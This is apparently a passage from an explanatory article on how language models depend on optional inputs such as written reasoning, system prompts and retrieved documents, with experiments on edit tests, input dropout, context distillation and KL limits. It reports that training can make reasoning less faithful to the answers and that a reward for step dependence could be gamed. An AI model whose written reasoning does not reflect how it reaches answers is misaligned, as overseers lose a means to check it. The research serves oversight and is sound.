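Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption does the most damage, and place it 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. But in their own results it ranges from step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on GSM8K to the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, so it isn't a safe general rule for where to cut reasoning short.

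Another of their results shows that a successful probe may prove little. In a bracket-matching task, a probe on Gemma's hidden states identified how many brackets were still open with 82% accuracy, but Gemma got none of the final answers right. Ye and colleagues infer that the model had the information and failed to use it. But each reasoning step includes the number of open brackets, and the probe read the hidden state at the end of the step, so it could have just picked up a number already in the text.

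### When another path takes over

Blocking one path is weak evidence when the network has others. Suppose a path normally adds 4 points to the right answer's score, and a second path adds nothing. If the second path starts to add 3 points when an experimenter blocks the first, the score falls by only 1:

observed drop = contribution of the blocked path − extra contribution of the paths that take over

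When a test disables one path, a second may take over, so the first looks unimportant even though it produced the whole effect in the ordinary run. Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from simple duplication, in which both paths are active from the start. Self-repair and duplication can each hide a dependence.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, found that even a small error in written reasoning can cause such a switch. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers step by step. To solve 111 + 435, for instance, it first reached 511 and then wrote "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the 511 in that step to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or still wrote 541.

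Averaged over the tested steps, the result followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original. One simple interpretation is that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

To test this interpretation, they made the same kind of change inside the network, one layer at a time. For the step in the example, the result mostly followed the change when it was made in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later layers. This suggests that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the network then uses information from other positions. A change in the middle layers comes too late for that adjustment but early enough to affect the result.

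They then fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others:

| Attention patterns | Results that followed the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Taken from other problems with an edited step | 14.7% |
| Taken from other problems without edits | 73.3% |

With the attention patterns of an ordinary run, the model usually followed the altered number. The middle row, a control, shows that holding the patterns fixed doesn't produce this effect alone. The model probably does use the earlier number in ordinary runs, and the edit shifts its attention elsewhere. It could still draw on the correct 511 in the previous step or the original problem in the context.

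Planted-error tests may therefore understate how much a model normally relies on its reasoning. The 73.3% comes from an artificial combination of edited text and ordinary attention, so it doesn't directly measure that reliance either. The evidence also covers only easy sums, which the model may be able to do without writing anything down.

Patching can also overstate a value's importance. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant value activated a dormant path and altered the output. So a successful patch shows that a value can affect the answer, but the value may not have affected it in the original run. Blocking several paths together, or holding the rest of the network fixed, makes it harder for self-repair to hide an effect.

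Whether to correct for self-repair depends on the purpose of the test. In the product-manual example, if the manual page goes missing, the network can still use any backup path when it answers the customer, so the uncorrected drop in performance is the right figure for the firm. An overseer who wants to know whether a model normally works through its written reasoning needs to separate the usual path from the backup, and removing the text alone can't do that.

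## Training methods that limit dependence

A developer who has measured a competence gap can try to remove it through training. The simplest method is input dropout, which withholds the optional input from a random share of the training examples so that the model also learns to work without it.

In the earlier linear example, the model estimated a signal from a main reading x and a better optional reading z, and ended up with a weight of only 1/6 on x. Suppose the training program now replaces z with zero in a random half of the examples. The average pushes on the two weights become:

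push on a = 1 − 2a − 0.5b

push on b = 0.5 × (1 − a − 1.25b)

The weight on z now holds back the weight on x half as much as before, because half of the examples contain nothing but x. Both pushes reach zero at a = 0.375 and b = 0.5. The same calculation works for other shares:

| Share of examples without z | Weight on x | Weight on z | Error with z | Error without z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.722 |
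| 10% | 0.219 | 0.625 | 0.170 | 0.658 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.479 | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.501 |

A model trained on x alone has an error of 0.5. Withholding z half the time therefore cuts the competence gap from 0.222 to 0.031, but adds 0.052 to the error when z is present. Withholding it 10% of the time adds almost no error when z is present, but leaves most of the gap.

This trade-off exists only because a single weight on x has to serve both situations. Let m be 1 when z is missing and 0 when it is present, and let the model use m to change its weight on x:

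estimate = (1/6 + m/3)·x + (4/6)·z

The error is now 0.167 with z and 0.5 without it, the best possible result in each case. A zero is a poor way to mark a missing reading, because a real reading can also be close to zero. Developers should therefore mark missing inputs explicitly, and the finished product has to use the same marker as the training data.

### Mixing throughout or stopping at the end

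Fan and colleagues trained on 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled text. Two special tokens enclosed each label, and unlabelled texts had the same two tokens with nothing between them, to mark the missing label. The researchers also put this empty pair before every test question. Adding the empty pair to standard training did not change the average score, so the tokens are not useful in themselves. The results apply to prompts that include the empty pair, and scores might be lower without it.

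Only the web addresses improved on standard training. The last column shows the effect of adding a suitable label, which the researchers chose by hand for each test.

| Training text | No worked examples | Five worked examples | Five examples and a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 46.7 | 46.7 | – |
| Web address on 90% | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format on 90% | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
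| Quality score on 90% | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Address and quality score on 90% | 45.8 | 46.1 | – |
| Web address, then a cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 | – |

With five worked examples, the model trained on addresses lost 0.5 points when the label was removed and still beat the never-given baseline. But 10% may not always be enough. Without worked examples, the model trained on quality scores was 0.9 points below the baseline on average and 4 points below it on CommonsenseQA, one of the two tests where scores fell most when Gao and colleagues labelled every document. These are single runs, so differences of less than a point may be chance.

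Mixing has a practical advantage over a cooldown because every version of the model saved during training can already work without labels, whereas a cooldown has to finish first. The two schedules scored about the same in Gao and colleagues' study, so the choice between them probably depends more on convenience than on accuracy.

Developers can also avoid the problem by putting the label after the text. The model then learns to predict the label and can't use it to predict the text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that detailed topic labels gave the same average of 47.3 in either position, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Web addresses lost most of their benefit when moved from the front to the end, where the average fell from 47.7 to 46.8.

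Excluding a label from the loss does not limit dependence on it. *Step 3.5 Flash* excluded its labels from the loss after about 3.8 trillion tokens of training. From then on, the model no longer had to predict the labels, but it could still read them before every text.

### Answering with and without reasoning

Many current models have a switch in the chat template that turns written reasoning on or off. Like the marker m, this switch signals which situation the model is in. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes an unusually strong version of input dropout for reasoning. NVIDIA started from a small open Gemma model and used every reinforcement learning example in both modes, with twice as many examples without reasoning as with it.

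NVIDIA ran 18 of its tests in both modes. The averages are:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before this training | 57.9 | 50.1 | 7.8 |
| Bolt, after it | 63.7 | 56.1 | 7.6 |

The training raised both scores by about six points, so the gap between them barely changed. We can't tell how much the extra examples without reasoning contributed, because no run used a different ratio. The effect varied between tests. With reasoning off, the score rose from 35.7 to 61.5 on ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in conversation, but fell from 65.8 to 60.2 on LongMemEval, which tests memory of earlier conversations.

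NVIDIA had used much smaller shares before. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) removed the reasoning from a random 3% of its fine-tuning examples, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) removed it from 10%. Both also cut some of the remaining reasoning short so that the model would learn to answer when it reached its reasoning limit. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that when the software stopped the reasoning early, the model made up for it by writing a longer final answer, until it was trained on shortened reasoning.

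Reasoning that moves into the answer can make a model look more independent than it is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained three versions of a 7-billion-weight model on 80,000 examples each. One learned only from answers with reasoning, one only from direct answers, and one from a mixture of both. These are the results on competition mathematics, with the average length of the response:

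| Training examples | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning only | 86.7% (4,341 tokens) | – |
| Direct answers only | – | 53.1% (430 tokens) |
| Mixture | 86.1% (4,539 tokens) | 77.4% (2,971 tokens) |

With reasoning off, the mixed model beat the never-given baseline, a model trained only on direct answers, by 24 points. But it wrote nearly seven times as much text, and its answers were full of words such as "wait" and "hmm", because it was still reasoning in its answers instead of in the place set aside for reasoning.

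The researchers reduced this leakage by using more data, a larger share of direct answers, different questions for the two modes, and a first stage of training on reasoning alone. With reasoning off, their final recipe cut the average response on the mathematics test from 1,086 tokens to 586, and accuracy stayed at about 63%. On a set of science and mathematics exam questions, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the responses became shorter, although the researchers describe the recipe as maintaining accuracy. Much of the earlier score had evidently come from the leaked reasoning. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 75.4% on the mathematics test and 66.3% on the exam questions, although its training was not otherwise comparable.

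*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes giving the model one set of expert weights for reasoning mode and another for direct-answer mode, with the existing switch selecting between them. This resembles giving the linear model two separate weights on x. Separating the weights should reduce interference between the modes, but a skill practised in one mode may be less available in the other.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

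When the optional input is a fixed system prompt, a developer can use context distillation to make it unnecessary. In Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, it works like this:

1. The student model answers a question without the prompt.
2. A teacher model, usually a frozen copy of the original, reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer. At each token of the answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next one.
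3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over possible outputs of p × log(p/q)

The loss is zero when the student's and teacher's predictions are identical and positive otherwise. In the older, off-policy version, the teacher writes the answers instead of the student. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) formulates the two losses so that they differ only in who writes the text. A student that practises only on the teacher's answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

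Ye, Dong and colleagues distilled a medical prompt and a prompt for recognising harmful content. Each figure is accuracy on about 500 questions. The model had the prompt in its context only for the results in the second column.

| Prompt and model | Original | Original with prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
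| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmful content, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every student without the prompt did better than the original model with it. The researchers attribute a similar result in another experiment to the extra questions the student saw during distillation. The on-policy student scored higher in five of the six comparisons, although with 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points. This advantage is harder to interpret because on-policy training also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

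Distillation can damage other abilities. When the researchers distilled the harmful-content prompt into a smaller student, the off-policy version scored about four points lower on medical questions than the on-policy one. Freezing the teacher helped on a box-pushing puzzle, where the student reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when the teacher changed along with it. Distillation also makes a prompt harder to change, since an operator can edit a system prompt in a minute but would have to retrain the model to change a distilled one.

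A distilled model may also do worse if someone puts the prompt back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found this in most of their 14 combinations of model and task. The distillation loss covers only what the student does without the prompt, so training can change its behaviour with the prompt in unintended ways. To prevent this, they added a second penalty:

total loss = distillation loss + β × KL(output without prompt ‖ output with prompt)

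Anchoring means holding the first output fixed when calculating the second penalty, so that this penalty changes only the model's behaviour with the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the score without the prompt, then the score with it. For the two puzzles, the prompt is advice on how to play.

| Task and student | Original model | After distillation | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 65.3 | 74.7 / 75.3 |
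| Box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3 / 27.3 | 51.0 / 32.8 | 52.6 / 53.6 |
| Frozen-lake puzzle, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 / 75.8 | 63.8 / 52.6 | 69.5 / 65.4 |
| Frozen-lake puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 / 10.9 | 73.4 / 86.5 | 74.5 / 70.1 |

After ordinary distillation, the medical prompt turned 15.7% of the Llama student's correct answers into wrong ones. Anchoring reduced this to 1.6%, and it reduced the same kind of harm in 12 of the 14 combinations. However, the student in the last row still benefited from the advice after distillation, and anchoring removed that benefit. It lowered that student's score with the prompt by 16.4 points and raised its score without the prompt by 1.1 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

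### A limit on what the input can change

Penalising the difference between a model's outputs with and without an optional input also gives a mathematical limit on that input's influence. Let p(y|x,z) be the probability that the model gives answer y with main input x and optional input z, and let q(y|x) be the probability of y under a reference that receives only x. The penalty is the average of KL(p(y|x,z) ‖ q(y|x)) over the training inputs.

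The quantity to limit is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X), which measures how much z affects the answer once x is known. Let p(y|x) be the model's output averaged over the values that z can take. Then I(Y;Z|X) is the average KL divergence from p(y|x,z) to p(y|x). To compare it with the penalty, split the logarithm in two:

log [p(y|x,z) / q(y|x)] = log [p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

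Averaging both sides over the inputs and the model's answers gives:

average KL to the reference = I(Y;Z|X) + average KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x))

The last term can't be negative, so

I(Y;Z|X) ≤ average KL(p(y|x,z) ‖ q(y|x))

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question after reading one of two equally likely documents. It answers yes with probability 0.6 after one and 0.4 after the other, so its average is 0.5. The documents add 0.020 nats of information (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the reference also gives 0.5, the penalty equals that amount. A poor reference that gives 0.7 raises the penalty to 0.107 although the documents' influence is unchanged, so the limit still holds but is much looser.

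Pinsker's inequality turns the penalty into a limit on probabilities. For any answer, or group of answers,

change in probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the reference is the model without z, an average penalty of 0.02 nats means that adding or removing z changes the probability of any answer by at most 0.1 on average. In the yes-or-no example, the change from 0.5 to 0.6 almost reaches this limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues apply the same inequality to their anchoring penalty. Their version puts the output without the prompt first, which gives the same limit on probabilities but not the limit on information.

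The method came to language models from reinforcement learning. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents to find a goal in a maze and subtracted a penalty from their reward:

reward − β × KL(action probabilities with the goal ‖ action probabilities without it)

The researchers penalised the goal information in an internal code that the agent used to choose its actions. The actions can't contain more information about the goal than the code does, so the penalty limits the goal information in both. The agent learned general habits, such as moving through doors, and used the goal mainly where it had to choose a direction. After training in mazes with two rooms, it solved mazes with ten small rooms almost every time, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) derives a similar limit for agents, and *The Variational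 Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) extends the approach to a standard input combined with a privileged one.

The main weakness of the limit is that it applies to an average, which can hide rare, large effects. Suppose an input has no effect on 99 questions out of 100, but on the last it raises the probability of an answer from 0.135 to 1. That question contributes 2 nats, so the average is only 0.02 nats. If the input is a forged document and that question is about a drug dose, the model could give a dangerous answer despite the low average. A developer should therefore check the largest values as well as the average.

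The limit also applies to whole answers. A penalty of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the change. If a model always picks its most probable answer, even a tiny change can reverse a close decision. Raising the probability of yes from 0.48 to 0.52 adds about 0.003 nats to the penalty but changes the answer from no to yes.

The penalty works against the purpose of an input that carries new facts. If a document should raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 95%, the penalty on that question is about 4.2 nats, which is more than the total penalty for 200 questions at an average of 0.02 nats each. The method suits source labels, or prompts that should have only a slight effect, but not a patient's record.

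### Missing and misleading documents

Input dropout for retrieval means replacing the useful document with irrelevant ones, or with nothing, in some training examples. In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, training with irrelevant passages nearly halved the competence gap on one set of facts. A developer can also corrupt the useful document, for example by changing a name or date, so that the model learns not to copy everything it reads.

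The linear example suggests that omission and corruption prepare a model for different failures. Suppose that instead of withholding z, the training program adds noise to it, raising the variance of its noise from 0.25 to 1. The best weights are then 1/3 on each reading. These are the errors of the three models:

| Training | Normal z | Missing z | Noisy z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal z only | 0.167 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
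| z missing half the time | 0.219 | 0.531 | 0.406 |
| Noisy z only | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.333 |

Each training method gives the best results under the condition it trains for. Training with z missing or wrong makes the model rely on z less, so it performs worse when z is correct. A model paired with a retrieval system that sometimes returns nothing and sometimes returns errors would need training examples of both.

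Training with documents also requires deciding what the model should answer when the useful document is missing. Training it to give the right answer strengthens recall if the fact is in its weights, but rewards guessing if it isn't, in which case it is better to train the model to say it doesn't know. False documents are harder to handle, because when nothing in the text or the weights reveals the error, training the model to reject it can only teach the model to distrust documents in general, including correct ones.

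An operator can also change the balance without training. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, introduced CK-PLUG, which calculates the probabilities for each new token twice, with and without the document. If the document makes the model less certain, which may indicate a conflict with its memory, the method replaces the usual score of each likely token with:

score = α × log p(without) + (1 − α) × log [p(with) / p(without)]

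Setting α to 1 favours the model's memory, and setting it to 0 favours tokens that the document made more probable. At 0.5, the score reduces to half of log p(with), which leaves the tokens in their usual order, so the model should behave much as it normally does. The results for Llama-3-8B on questions with false documents bear this out:

| Setting | Document's answer | Answer from memory | Memory's share of the two |
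|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The operator still has to know how reliable the documents are, because the model should follow a maintained company database closely but not a search that returns forged pages. *Parameters vs. Context* describes an automatic version that sets α from the model's uncertainty with and without the document. With ordinary search results, it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.1% to 46.7% on questions that require several facts, and lowered it from 86.4% to 86.1% on fact-checking.

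CK-PLUG requires an extra calculation for every token. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the dependence returns when someone turns the method off. If a false document makes the model more certain, the method detects no conflict and doesn't adjust the answer.

### Making written reasoning matter more

If overseers want a model to depend on its written reasoning, training it to answer both with and without that reasoning is counterproductive, because the examples without reasoning teach it to answer without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also weaken the link between the model's reasoning and its answers. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

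Asking a model to rely on its reasoning steps doesn't seem to help much. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary when it classified film reviews. It wrote an average of 17.6 steps, up from 12.3 without the instruction, but deleting one changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% without the instruction.

Several groups have tried to train models directly to make their answers depend on their written reasoning. One method rewards reasoning that lets another model predict how the answers would change if the questions were different. Another changes an operation in the written reasoning and trains the model to change its answer accordingly. A third makes the model unlearn memorised answers during reinforcement learning, so that it has fewer of them to use in place of reasoning.

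Basu and Chakraborty's method rewards the model when its answer depends on individual steps. They report an average reward of −0.13, compared with −0.34 for two other methods. This is weak evidence for their method, because it trains directly on that reward and the other two don't. A model could also earn a higher reward by never repeating a result or checking its work, which would only make its reasoning more fragile.

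Blocking all written reasoning would be a more direct test of success. Basu and Chakraborty believe this test shows that some models already need their reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 classified 79% of film reviews correctly with reasoning and only 3% without it. But guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring software probably failed to find an answer in most of the replies, as seems to have happened with o4-mini. The researchers still got 0% with stricter formatting instructions, but that doesn't rule out a scoring failure.

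Even if the training worked, every answer that needed written reasoning would take longer and cost more, and users who turned reasoning off to save time would get worse results. NVIDIA trained Bolt for fast voice assistants and robots, where those delays matter, and deliberately made it better at answering without reasoning.
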